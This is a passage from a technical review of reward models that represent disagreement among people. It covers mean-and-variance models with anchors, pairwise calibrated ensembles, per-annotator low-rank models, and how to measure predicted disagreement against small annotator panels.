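These scores don't vary between people. The judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a language model's answers. If the reward model could predict the judge perfectly, it would minimise the anchor loss by making every curve extremely narrow. If half the public loves a response, the other half hates it, and the judge scores it between the thresholds, the anchor loss favours a narrow curve in the middle, even though nobody holds an opinion there.

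The variance that the model does learn from the anchors therefore reflects how hard the judge's score is to predict from the features. The votes still affect σ through the other loss, so the final σ mixes disagreement between people with the model's difficulty in imitating the judge. The outputs alone don't show how much comes from each.

Fang and colleagues checked the predicted widths against true ones only in a simulation. They represented prompts and responses as lists of ten random numbers, set the true means and standard deviations with fixed formulas, and drew both the votes and the anchors from the resulting distributions. With anchors, the model recovered the means and the widths. It still clearly outperformed a model without anchors after they changed up to 40% of the anchors at random. These results support the mathematics, but the simulated anchors satisfy the crucial assumption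 by design. A real judge's errors are also unlikely to be random, since a judge that favors long answers will do so consistently.

On the real datasets, Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation between the predicted means and standard deviations without anchors, and a weaker one with anchors. They take this as evidence that the model has separated quality from uncertainty about preferences. The weaker correlation does show that the predicted standard deviation is no longer largely a copy of the predicted mean, but the standard deviation may still not match how much people disagree.

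Human ratings would make better anchors. HelpSteer2 has several people's 1–5 ratings for each response, and every rating can supply both labels, as in the example with thresholds of 2.5 and 4.5. Fang and colleagues mention human annotators as a possible source of anchor labels but didn't use them. They also count "clearly better" and "slightly better" as the same vote, which discards the information Zhang and colleagues use to set the scale. Fang and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether anchors improve on graded labels.

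Related models use a variance for other purposes. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses a predicted variance, which is meant to capture variation in human judgements, and an ensemble, whose members' disagreement is meant to capture the model's own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* learns a mean and a variance from chosen and rejected responses, but it attributes the variance to inconsistent labels and treats a wide distribution as a sign that the reward may be unreliable. It doesn't estimate what share of people hold each view.

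*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates the reward of each answer and people's "rationality", meaning how reliably they choose the answer with the higher reward. This allows some people to be more consistent than others, but it doesn't represent a minority with the opposite taste. The confidence intervals for the rewards measure uncertainty from limited data, so they would narrow as more people voted, even if those people kept disagreeing.

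### When opinion has two peaks

Even with a perfect scale, a normal curve has only one peak. The earlier response, which 80% of people score at 1 and 20% at −3, has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6. A normal curve with those values puts 22% of people between −1 and 0, where there are actually none, and only 8% below −2, where there are actually 20%. A response that 80% of people score at −0.6 and 20% at 3.4 has the same mean and standard deviation, so the model can't distinguish a response that a minority hates from one that a minority loves.

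The wrong shape also distorts predicted votes. Against a bland response that everyone scores at 0.5, the divisive response gets 80% of the vote, but the normal curve with the correct mean and standard deviation predicts 43%. A model trained on the votes can fit them only with an incorrect mean or standard deviation. If it keeps the standard deviation at 1.6, it needs a mean of 1.85, which is higher than anyone's actual score.

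Thresholds can make this worse, because the formulas for μ and σ assume a normal distribution. Suppose 77.5% of people rate a response 5, 5% rate it 3 or 4, and 17.5% rate it 1. The mean rating is about 4.2 and the standard deviation about 1.5. With thresholds at 2.5 and 4.5, the formulas give a mean of 12.9, although the highest possible rating is 5, and a standard deviation of 11.2. If nobody chose the middle ratings, z₁ and z₂ would be equal and the formula for σ would divide by zero. A developer can still take a very large σ as a sign that the public is divided, but can't tell from it how many people are on each side.

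## Representing a population by several reward functions

A developer can represent a population by several complete reward functions, each of which gives every response one score, and count how many favour each response in a pair. With one function for each camp, this method can describe a public split into two opposed camps, which a normal curve cannot. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such an ensemble should be pairwise calibrated, meaning that for every pair, the share of functions that favour a response matches the share of people who prefer it.

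The members of an ensemble that measures a model's own uncertainty converge as the data grows, but the members of a pairwise calibrated ensemble should continue to differ as long as people's preferences do.

### Pairwise calibration

Each function j has a weight αⱼ, and the weights add up to one. The predicted vote share for response A over response B is the total weight of the functions that score A higher:

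predicted share = sum of αⱼ over every j with rⱼ(A) > rⱼ(B).

Suppose three reward functions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third score response A higher than response B. The predicted share of people who prefer A is then 70%. If the actual share is 60%, the squared error is 0.01. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if its average squared error is at most ε over prompts and pairs of responses generated by the starting language model. An ε of 0.01 means a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

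Pairwise calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration. If the responses in each pair are in random order, a model that always predicts 50% is calibrated in the ordinary sense, because the first response wins half the time. It is pairwise calibrated only if people are evenly split on every pair.

The prediction depends only on how each function ranks the responses, so the ensemble, like a Bradley-Terry model, can't show how many people would call response A harmful.

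### A cycle that no single score can reproduce

Suppose a population has three equal groups, which rank three responses as follows.

| Group | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Result | | A, by 2 to 1 | B, by 2 to 1 | C, by 2 to 1 |

Even when each group's preferences are consistent, the majority's preferences can form a cycle. Cai and Zheng (2026) discuss this in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* as Condorcet's paradox, in which every response loses to at least one other.

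A Bradley-Terry model needs a score gap of 0.69 between A and B to predict that two thirds of people prefer A to B, and the same gap between B and C to predict that two thirds prefer B to C. These gaps add up to 1.39, so the model predicts that 80% prefer A to C, when only 33% do. Its best fit to all three pairs gives the responses equal scores and predicts an even split on each pair. Normally distributed scores can't reproduce these majorities either. With them, the response with the higher mean always wins the majority, regardless of the variances or correlations, and A's mean can't be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

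Independent scores of other shapes can produce a weaker cycle. Suppose B always scores 3, A scores 4 with probability 62% and 1 otherwise, and C scores 5 with probability 38% and 2 otherwise. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 62% of the time. By a known result in probability theory, no three independent distributions can do better on all three pairs, so even a flexible categorical model that draws scores independently cannot reach two thirds on all of them. Three reward functions, one for each group, reproduce the shares exactly.

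Using several reward functions also helps when majority preferences don't form a cycle. If two thirds of people prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, the share who prefer A to C could be anything from 33% to 100%. A Bradley-Terry model that fits the first two shares always predicts 80%. But a developer needs at least three responses to the same prompt to observe either a cycle or this variation, and HelpSteer2 has only two.

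### How many functions are enough

One reward function per person would be perfectly calibrated, provided that everyone has consistent preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that far fewer are enough for an approximate match. If k people are drawn at random and each one's reward function gets a weight of 1/k, the squared error on a pair where a share p prefer A is p(1 − p)/k on average over all possible draws. This is at most 1/(4k). Some draw must do at least as well as the average, so there is an ensemble with an error of at most 1/(4k).

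| Functions | Guaranteed average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.031 | 18 points |
| 25 | 0.010 | 10 points |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 5 points |

The guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the population or the number of prompts. A well-chosen ensemble can do much better than the guarantee, as the three functions for the cycle show. But the proof uses people's complete preferences, which a developer never sees.

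Finding a perfect ensemble from vote shares alone is much harder. For one prompt with m responses, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward functions are always enough, which is 29 for eight responses. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding these functions is NP-hard even if the developer knows every share exactly, so there is almost certainly no method that stays fast as m grows.

An ensemble may include reward functions that most people would strongly disagree with. A function's disagreement score is the chance that it and a randomly chosen annotator favour different responses. A function is an outlier if its score is more than β times the lowest achievable score. The theorem shows that outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight in a perfectly calibrated ensemble, and that removing them changes any predicted share by at most that much. Suppose 90% of people share one set of rankings and 10%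 hold the exact opposite. The majority's function has a disagreement score of 0.1 and the minority's has 0.9. With β = 8, the minority's function is an outlier and the limit is 14%. Removing that function raises the predicted share of people who favour the majority's choice from 90% to 100%.

That change removes the minority from the prediction. The theorem is also weak for populations that disagree a lot. If majorities average 74%, the lowest achievable disagreement is 0.26. No score can exceed 1, so β has to stay below about 3.8 for anything to count as an outlier. Removing outliers could then shift a prediction by 35 points or more.

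### Training the functions one at a time

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble in sequence, with a method called forward stagewise additive modelling.

1. Train a reward model on the observed vote shares, using squared error.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the observed one. The difference is the residual.
3. Train another reward model on the residuals, leaving the earlier ones unchanged.
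4. Refit all the weights, and repeat from step 2 until the error on validation data stops falling.

Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A, and the first function scores A higher. With all the weight on that function, the predicted share is 100% and the residual is −0.25. The negative residual pushes the second function to favour B. If it does, a weight of 0.75 on the first function and 0.25 on the second matches the observed share.

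The published loss compares the residual directly with the logistic function of the new score gap. A pair that the ensemble predicts perfectly has a residual of 0, which on this scale means a strong preference for the second response. If the order of responses is random, these false preferences cancel out and the effective target is 0.5 plus the residual, so the method works as intended. If the data always listed the majority's choice first, the second function would learn to oppose the majority even on unanimous pairs.

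Training and prediction also treat the scores differently. In training, the first function could learn a gap of 1.10 in favor of A, which the logistic function converts to 75%. The finished ensemble discards the size of the gap and counts the function as one vote for A, so it needs a second function to recover information that was already in the first function's scores.

### The experiments and their baseline

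Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight reward functions, each based on Llama 3 8B, on four datasets. The fourth, Reddit TL;DR, contains comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The votes in PersonalLLM come from its ten reward models, and those in the other three datasets come from people.

| Dataset | Pairs | Judges per pair | Average majority | Baseline's error minus error of always predicting 50% |
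|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | +0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | +0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% | −0.09 |

The HelpSteer2 figure is probably a count of responses, since that dataset has about 11,000 prompts with two responses each.

The baseline is a hypothetical single reward function that, for every pair, gives the higher reward to the response most annotators preferred. If 75% of annotators prefer A, this function in effect predicts 100%, a squared error of 0.0625. No single function can have a lower error if only its ranking of the two responses is counted. On prompts held out from training, ensembles of two to four functions had a lower error than this baseline on all four datasets, and the improvement levelled off at around six functions.

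The baseline is easy to beat when people are closely divided, as the last column shows. For a majority share p, its squared error is (1 − p)², while always predicting 50% gives (p − 0.5)². The baseline's error is larger by 0.75 − p, so always predicting 50% does better whenever the average majority is below 75%. Two functions with equal weights and exactly opposite scores predict 50% for every pair, so an ensemble of two could beat the baseline comfortably on MultiPref without having learned anything about people. The Reddit result is better evidence, because always predicting 50% does clearly worse than the baseline there.

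The experiments also omit the most obvious baseline, a single Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels, with its score gap converted into a vote share. When each prompt has only two responses, as in HelpSteer2, such a model can in principle match every vote share. The results show that several reward functions, each casting a vote, describe a divided population better than one function casting a single vote. They don't show that several functions do better than one function whose score gaps are converted into vote shares.

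Small panels also add to the measured error. If the public is evenly divided and four people judge each pair, even a perfect ensemble has an average squared error of 0.0625 against the observed shares. This added error is the same for every model tested on the same pairs, so it doesn't change their ranking.

Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble's error on its training data approaches its error on new data as the dataset grows, but their bound is far too loose to apply to these experiments. For eight functions that each learn only a weighted sum of 4,096 features (the width of Llama 3 8B), the bound allows any gap between the two errors until the dataset has about 39 million pairs.

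To test whether the functions differ, each one was used to rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings were compared with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 on PersonalLLM and from 0.22 to 0.50 on Reddit. On MultiPref, the second function had a negative correlation with six of the other seven, as we would expect if part of the improvement came from pulling predictions towards 50%. Low correlations show that the functions differ, but poorly trained functions would differ too.

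### Different populations with the same vote shares

Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble may not resemble the population. Suppose half the people in one population rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, while in another population half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. In both populations, people split evenly on every pair, but B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second. An ensemble that matches one population's pairwise vote shares also matches the other's, so it can predict every pairwise vote share correctly and still mispredict what people would choose from all three.

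Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this, and aim to find any ensemble that matches the shares, not to recover the true mix of preferences. To learn more, they suggest collecting rankings, or each person's favourite from a larger set. In this example, asking people for their favourite of the three would distinguish the two populations.

The same problem arises across prompts. If two functions have equal weights, a developer could swap their scores on every prompt about poetry without changing any predicted share. A function that favours short poems and cautious medical advice therefore needn't correspond to anyone who likes both.

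### Modelling each annotator and counting

The alternative is to predict each annotator's preferences separately and count the results, which requires knowing who made each judgement. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) uses low-rank reward modelling, which learns a small set of shared basis functions and a list of weights for each annotator. An annotator's score for a response is the weighted sum of the basis functions' scores for it. Training fits both the functions and the weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss on each annotator's own comparisons.

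Suppose there are two base reward functions, and response A scores 2 higher than response B on the first and 2 lower on the second. A person who weights them 0.8 and 0.2 has a reward gap of 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 and prefers A, while a person who weights them 0.3 and 0.7 has a gap of 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8 and prefers B. Counting each person's preferred response gives A a vote share of 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first person would choose A 77% of the time and the second 31%, so A's expected share in a single round of voting is 54%. With enough comparisons from each person, this approach can help separate disagreement between people from each person's inconsistency, which vote shares alone cannot do.

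PersonalLLM's simulated users have the same structure, with ten ready-made reward models as the bases. The original low-rank method rules out negative weights, but Freedman allows them, so that one person can dislike a quality that another enjoys.

Learning the bases takes a large dataset with annotator identities, but Freedman cites evidence that ten comparisons can then be enough to estimate a new person's weights. With so little data, a personal model may lean towards the average annotator, and counting the predictions of many such models would then understate the minority's share. For example, if 40% of people prefer B but most of those people's models predict A, the predicted share for B will be well below 40%.

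Group models need fewer judgements from each person, but the developer has to know who belongs to which group. For example, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method for serving different responses to different groups that needs this information both in training and in use. Halpern and colleagues avoid groups partly because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

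Modeling each group separately is most useful when the population's makeup changes. Suppose one group ranks three responses A, B, C, the other ranks them C, B, A, and the first group grows from 50% to 80% of the population. A developer with a model of each group only has to change the weights to predict correctly that 80% now prefer B to C. An ensemble whose two functions rank the responses A, C, B and B, C, A would have been equally well calibrated before the change. If the developer raises the first function's weight to 80%, this ensemble correctly predicts that 80% prefer A to B, but wrongly predicts that only 20% prefer B to C. No choice of weights gets both right, so the developer would have to train new functions.

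Freedman also plans for changes in people's values. The system selects responses by the votes of a "jury" of personal reward models. To update the jury, a developer asks new participants a subset of the original questions and fits their weights while keeping the bases fixed. Freedman's proof of concept simulates annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose weights on six moral concerns follow assumed distributions. For example, the average weight on equality is −1.0 for sixteenth-century traditionalists and 1.2 for twenty-first-century progressives. Real people could also disagree about something none of the original bases measures, and new weights could not represent that disagreement.

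## Measuring predictions against observed judgements

To test a distributional reward model, a developer collects several people's judgements of responses outside the training data and compares them with the model's predictions. The result depends heavily on the measure used for the comparison. Several common measures give a better score to a prediction that swaps the majority and minority judgements than to one that gets the average reward right.

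### Two wrong predictions

In the running example, 80% of people call a response helpful and harmless, and 20% call it unhelpful and harmful. The table adds two invented predictions, P and Q.

| Category | Reward | Observed | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Neutral, harmless | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Unhelpful, harmless | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Helpful, harmful | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
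| Neutral, harmful | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unhelpful, harmful | −3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

P describes a fairly contented majority and a dissatisfied fifth, though it misses that the fifth see harm. Q gets the population backwards.

Let fᵢ be the predicted share of category i and oᵢ the observed share. The absolute error in a category is |fᵢ − oᵢ|, which shows where a prediction went wrong. The average over the six categories is 0.33 for P and 0.20 for Q. This average depends on the number of categories. Adding four categories that nobody chose or predicted would lower P's average to 0.20, the same as Q's average over the original six.

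Total variation avoids that problem. It is half the sum of the errors,

total variation = ½ (|f₁ − o₁| + … + |f₆ − o₆|),

and equals the amount of probability in the wrong categories. The next table compares it with the other measures, including the Brier score, which a later part of this section defines.

| Measure | Perfect prediction | P | Q | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.2 | P |
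| Variance | 2.56 | 0.36 | 2.56 | Q |
| Average category error | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Q |
| Total variation | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Q |
| Cross-entropy | 0.50 | Infinite | 1.33 | Q |
| Brier score | 0.32 | 1.68 | 1.04 | Q |
| Transport distance | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | P |

Q has exactly the right variance because variance measures how far apart people's judgements are and does not depend on which side has more people. Q also scores better on the category measures, because they don't take into account how close one category is to another. For example, they count "neutral, harmless" and "unhelpful, harmful" as equally far from "helpful, harmless". P assigns no probability to the two categories that people chose, so it gets the worst possible total variation, the same as a prediction that everyone will call the response neutral and harmful.

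Transport distance takes the rewards into account. Turning P into the observed distribution means moving 80% of the probability by 0.5 and 20% by 2, for a distance of 0.8. For Q, 60% has to move the whole length of the scale, for a distance of 2.4. The order of P and Q doesn't depend on how badly the developer rates the worst category. If that category's reward is −1 or lower, Q's distance is always three times P's.

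P is not a safe prediction despite its good transport distance, because it gives the three harmful categories a combined share of 0%, when the observed share is 20%. Q gives them 80%. A developer who cares mainly about harm should report the error in this share separately. Wu and Bodhwani give a similar warning about small distances. If people's answers divide 70%, 20% and 10%, a prediction of 70%, 30% and 0% and one of 60%, 30% and 10% both have a total variation distance of 0.1, but the first leaves out an answer that one person in ten gave.

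### Which responses divide people

Sometimes a developer only needs to know which responses are divisive, for example to send them to human reviewers. The predicted variance minus the observed variance shows whether a model predicts too much or too little disagreement. This difference is meaningless for a mean-and-variance model trained only on wins and losses, because the unit of its variances is arbitrary.

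A correlation is less sensitive to the unit. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use Pearson's correlation between predicted and observed variances across items:

correlation = covariance of the two variances / (standard deviation of the predicted ones × standard deviation of the observed ones).

The Pearson correlation between predicted and observed variances is 1 when they rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Multiplying every predicted variance by ten leaves the correlation unchanged, but it would change if the predicted variances were on a different scale for each prompt.

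Ni and colleagues use yes-or-no questions, where the variance is p(1 − p) if a share p of people answer yes. They show that the correlation can miss large errors. If 40% and 50% of people answer yes to two items and the model predicts 10% and 20%, the correlation is perfect, although the model greatly underestimates the disagreement. In another example, the model predicts 80% when the observed share is 20%, which is wrong but gives the right variance. They therefore also report the average absolute difference between the predicted and observed shares, |f − o|, which is the total variation distance for a yes-or-no question. They call this measure distributional alignment, although lower values are better.

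That average has a limitation too, because it doesn't measure whether a model ranks items in the right order. Suppose the observed shares for two items are 33% and 40%. One model predicts 40% and 33%, for an average error of 7 points, and another predicts 15% and 40%, for an average error of 9. Only the second model correctly identifies the more divisive item, even though its average error is larger.

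For pairs of responses, Zhang and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The model gives each pair a disagreement score, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from the rest, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three diverging pairs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two other pairs score 0.5 and 0.2, the diverging pair scores higher in five of the six comparisons, so AUROC is 0.83.

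How a model's outputs become a disagreement score matters as much as the outputs. For single-score reward models, Zhang and colleagues treat a small gap between the two scores as a sign of disagreement. For mean-and-variance models they compute

|μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB),

where a lower value means more disagreement, and they choose λ using 500 development pairs. Suppose the two means are equal in two pairs, but every σ is 0.2 in one and 2 in the other. With λ = 1 the values are −0.4 and −4, so the formula separates a pair of interchangeable responses from a pair of divisive ones. A score gap of zero can't do this.

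AUROC measures only the order of the scores. A model that predicted 2% disagreement for every diverging pair and 1% for every other pair would get a perfect 1. A detector with a respectable AUROC can also raise many false alarms, because strongly diverging pairs are rare, making up 11% of MultiPref. If a detector catches half of them and wrongly flags 20% of the other pairs, out of 1,000 pairs it flags 55 correctly and 178 incorrectly, so fewer than a quarter of its flags are correct.

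Strongly diverging pairs are rare, which also makes the AUROC imprecise. Zhang and colleagues tested on 500 pairs per dataset, which for MultiPref means about 55 strongly diverging pairs. With that many, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04, by a standard approximation.

### Scoring against single judgements

The Brier score, like cross-entropy, can score a prediction against one person's judgement at a time. It is the squared distance between the prediction and the person's one-hot vector. If the person chooses category k, the score is (1 − fₖ)² plus the squares of the other predicted shares. Both scores are lowest on average when a model predicts the true shares, so a model can't improve its average score by exaggerating or hiding disagreement.

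The average Brier score divides into two parts:

average Brier score = Σ(fᵢ − oᵢ)² + (1 − Σoᵢ²).

Only the first part depends on the prediction. In the running example the second part is 0.32, so the best possible score is 0.32 rather than zero. When two models predict the same judgements, the second part cancels out of the difference between their Brier scores. That difference is therefore a fair estimate of the difference between their true squared errors, even with only one judgement per response, as is typical in preference data.

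Cross-entropy penalises confident omissions far more severely. P's cross-entropy is infinite because P gives no probability to either of the categories people chose. If it gave each of them 0.1%, its cross-entropy would be 6.9, still well above the 1.79 for a prediction that divides probability evenly among the six categories. Q's is 1.33, so cross-entropy ranks a prediction that gets the population backwards above one that uses no information about it. The Brier score reverses that order, with 1.04 for Q and 0.83 for the even prediction. Reporting both scores would make a failure like Q's easier to notice.

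Some papers replace cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is always finite. It compares each distribution with their midpoint m:

JS = ½ KL(f to m) + ½ KL(o to m).

P and the observed distribution don't overlap, so their divergence is at its maximum of log 2, about 0.69. The divergence between Q and the observed distribution is 0.19. Like total variation, the divergence ignores how similar the categories are.

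### Calibration within a category

To check calibration for harm, a developer collects all the responses for which the model predicts that about 20% of people will choose a harmful category, and counts how many of the judgements of those responses did. If the model is calibrated, the figure is close to 20%. Repeating this for other ranges, or bins, gives a calibration error:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of responses in the bin) × |average predicted share − average observed share|.

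This check works well even with few annotators per response because it combines judgements of many responses. If a bin has 200 responses, each judged by four independent annotators, and the true share is 20% for every response, the observed average has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Even a perfect model's total error will be slightly above zero, because chance errors in different bins all count as positive and can't cancel. Very narrow bins increase this excess.

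A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless for telling responses apart. Suppose nobody objects to half the responses and 40% of people object to each of the others. A model that predicts 20% for every response is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is worse than that of a model that predicts 0% for the first half and 40% for the second.

A model can also predict the overall average correctly while making opposite errors in different groups. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose answer A. A model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second gets the overall share of 50% right, but its total variation distance is 0.6 in each group. A developer who plans to reweight the groups for a new population therefore needs to check the predictions for each group separately.

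### The effect of few annotators

So far the observed shares have been exact. With only n annotators, chance errors in the observed share o add p(1 − p)/n to the expected squared error in each category, where p is the population's share. For a share of 20% and four annotators this is 0.04, a typical error of 20 points even for a perfect prediction. For any prediction f,

average of (f − o)² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)/n.

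The developer doesn't know p, but can estimate the last term from the votes. The average of o(1 − o) is (n − 1)/n times p(1 − p), so

corrected squared error = (f − o)² − o(1 − o)/(n − 1).

If the model predicts 20% and one of four annotators objects, the corrected error is 0.0025 − 0.0625 = −0.06. The error for a single response can be negative, but only the average over many responses is meaningful, and for a perfect model that average is zero.

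The plain variance of four annotators' judgements is on average a quarter below the true variance, so a perfect model would appear to overestimate disagreement by a third. Multiplying the plain variance by n/(n − 1), here 4/3, removes this bias but leaves a lot of noise. In the running example, the true variance is 2.56, but the corrected variance is 0 when all four annotators agree, which happens 41% of the time, and 4 or 5.33 otherwise. The average squared difference between predicted and observed variances would consist largely of this noise.

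The n/(n − 1) correction isn't exact for HelpSteer2, because disputed responses got extra judgements. If such a dataset records the order of the judgements, a developer can drop all but the first three, which are a fair sample because the decision to collect more came after them.

Total variation and transport distance have no equally simple correction, because both use absolute differences. With four annotators, the true distribution in the running example has an average total variation of 0.16 and an average transport distance of 0.66. With three, its average transport distance is 0.82, slightly worse than the 0.80 for a prediction that nobody will object. Transport distance's bias towards the median can therefore distort evaluation as well as training. The squared version, the ranked probability score, doesn't have this problem, and P also scores better than Q on it, with 0.40 against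 1.44.

### Estimating the best attainable score

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a perfect model would get on the same data. For squared error summed over the categories, the votes give the answer directly. A developer computes

(1 − Σoᵢ²) / (n − 1)

for each response and averages it over the dataset. In the running example with four annotators this comes to 0.08 on average. A model whose error is 0.09 would then have little left to gain, while one with an error of 0.20 would be well short of the limit.

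For the correlation and AUROC, simulation is easier. The developer chooses a mixture of true shares that reproduces how often real panels split four to none, three to one or two to two, then draws simulated votes from it and scores the true shares against them. The limits can be low. Suppose half of all pairs divide the public evenly, the other half divide it 90 to 10, and nobody calls a tie. With four annotators, a perfect model's variances would correlate at only 0.57 with the observed variances. Its AUROC would be 0.78 if every pair without a unanimous vote counted as diverging. Several mixtures may reproduce the votes about equally well, so it makes sense to report a range.

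Estimating some other limits from the observed votes gives misleading results. For an evenly divided public, the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.69, but the entropy of four votes averages 0.54. A developer who took the second figure as the limit would think that a perfect model had room to improve. Accuracy has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues check whether a reward model gives the higher score to the response that each annotator chose, so its accuracy on a pair can't exceed the majority's share of the votes. When the public is evenly divided, that share averages 69% among four annotators, although no model's expected accuracy on new annotators' choices can exceed 50%.

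Another option is to measure how well the other annotators predict a held-out one, which gives a human baseline that a good model should beat. With four annotators per response, the average of the other three has an expected squared error a third higher than a perfect model's, because three votes give a noisy estimate of the mean judgement. A reward model that beats this baseline may therefore still be far from a perfect model's accuracy.

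### Spread across people and spread across prompts

Results tables often print a "±" after an average share, and readers may take it for disagreement between people. It may instead describe how much the predicted share varies from one prompt to another. Consider two sets of 100 responses:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How people judge the responses | Every response divides people 80% to 20% | Everyone likes 80 responses and finds the other 20 harmful |
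| Average share calling a response harmful | 20% | 20% |
| Standard deviation of that share across responses | 0 | 40 points |
| Average variance between people for one response | 2.56 | 0 |
| Variance of the mean rewards across responses | 0 | 2.56 |

People disagree about every response in set 1 and about none in set 2. The total variance of the rewards (the sum of the last two rows) is the same for both sets. An average share with a large "±" could therefore come from a population that agrees completely about each response.

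Li and colleagues give such a table for responses from several language models. For one model that had no reward training, the average predicted share for "helpful, harmless" is 23.51 ± 10.96%, and the caption doesn't explain the second number. A standard deviation of individual choices, each counted as 0% or 100%, would be about 42. A standard error of the average would be much smaller than 10.96 unless there were only a dozen or so prompts. The number is most likely a standard deviation across prompts, which doesn't measure how much people disagree about a typical response.

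At least one entry doesn't fit that reading. For one of the trained policies, the share for "unhelpful, harmful" is 0.15 ± 4.03%. Shares between 0% and 100% that average 0.15% can have a standard deviation of at most 3.9 points, which would require the model to predict 100% for a few responses and 0% for the rest. The entry may be a misprint. Either way, the table contains only the reward model's predictions and no human judgements, so it isn't evidence that those predictions are accurate.

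### Studies of predicting disagreement

Most research on predicting disagreement tests language models as substitutes for human annotators. *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators* (2024) compares the distribution of a GPT model's opinions with that of human annotators on the four datasets from the 2023 Learning With Disagreement shared task, in which research teams work on the same data. Ni and colleagues' study is more relevant to reward models because it includes HelpSteer2.

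The researchers used five datasets. One is about hate speech, three are about whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, and the last is about which of two chatbot responses people find more helpful. They tested language models with 8 to 671 billion parameters in 60 configurations, which differed in model size, kind of reasoning, method of obtaining a distribution, and whether the prompt included examples. For each dataset, they drew a random subset of 1,000 items and a high-disagreement subset of 200. In each high-disagreement item, at least two annotators rejected the majority's answer, and the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators.

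A model can state what percentage of people would answer yes, or it can answer the question many times and researchers can count its answers. Ni and colleagues compared the two methods in 120 matched settings. Stating a percentage was usually better for predicting the population's shares, with the better variance correlation in 95.0% of settings and the smaller average error on the random subsets in 92.5%. It was better at identifying the majority's answer in only 28.3%, as measured by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

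The comparison was somewhat unfair to repeated answers, though, because the prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would name the majority's answer in all ten replies the researchers sampled, which implies a share of 0% or 100%. The result is good evidence against estimating shares with this prompt, but it doesn't show how repeated sampling would do if the prompt asked the model to answer as a randomly chosen person. Wu and Bodhwani likewise warn that stated percentages, sampled answers and the probabilities a model assigns to the first word of its answer aren't interchangeable.

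Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models trained on problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics. They conclude that this training makes models worse at predicting disagreement. The figures below show how often the reasoning models did better.

| Subset and measure | Reasoning model better | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Random, variance correlation | 40% | No |
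| Random, average error in the share | 62% | Yes |
| Random, majority answer (F1) | 36% | Yes |
| High disagreement, average error in the share | 18% | Yes |

The same measure gives opposite results on the two subsets. Annotators agree about many of the random items, so a confident prediction often has a small error there, but it is bound to be wrong on the high-disagreement items.

The way Ni and colleagues chose the high-disagreement items also favours predictions near 50%. Suppose 20% of the population would answer yes to an item. Five annotators will still divide three to two about 26% of the time. When they do, the correct prediction of 20% differs from the annotators' split by 24 points on average, while a prediction of 50% differs by only 10. Requiring two dissenters reduces the effect of a single careless annotator, but it doesn't remove this bias. The table is therefore stronger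 evidence that reasoning models are overconfident on divisive items than that they are worse at recognising which items are divisive. Win rates also don't show how large the differences were.

For ordinary chat models, reasoning step by step before answering reduced the error in 72% of comparisons on the random subsets and 70% on the high-disagreement ones. Adding five examples to the prompt had mixed effects. It reduced the average error on random items in 80% of comparisons for hate speech, but in none for HelpSteer2. A technique that works for hate speech may therefore fail for judgements of chatbot responses, so a developer should test it on the kind of data the reward model will score.

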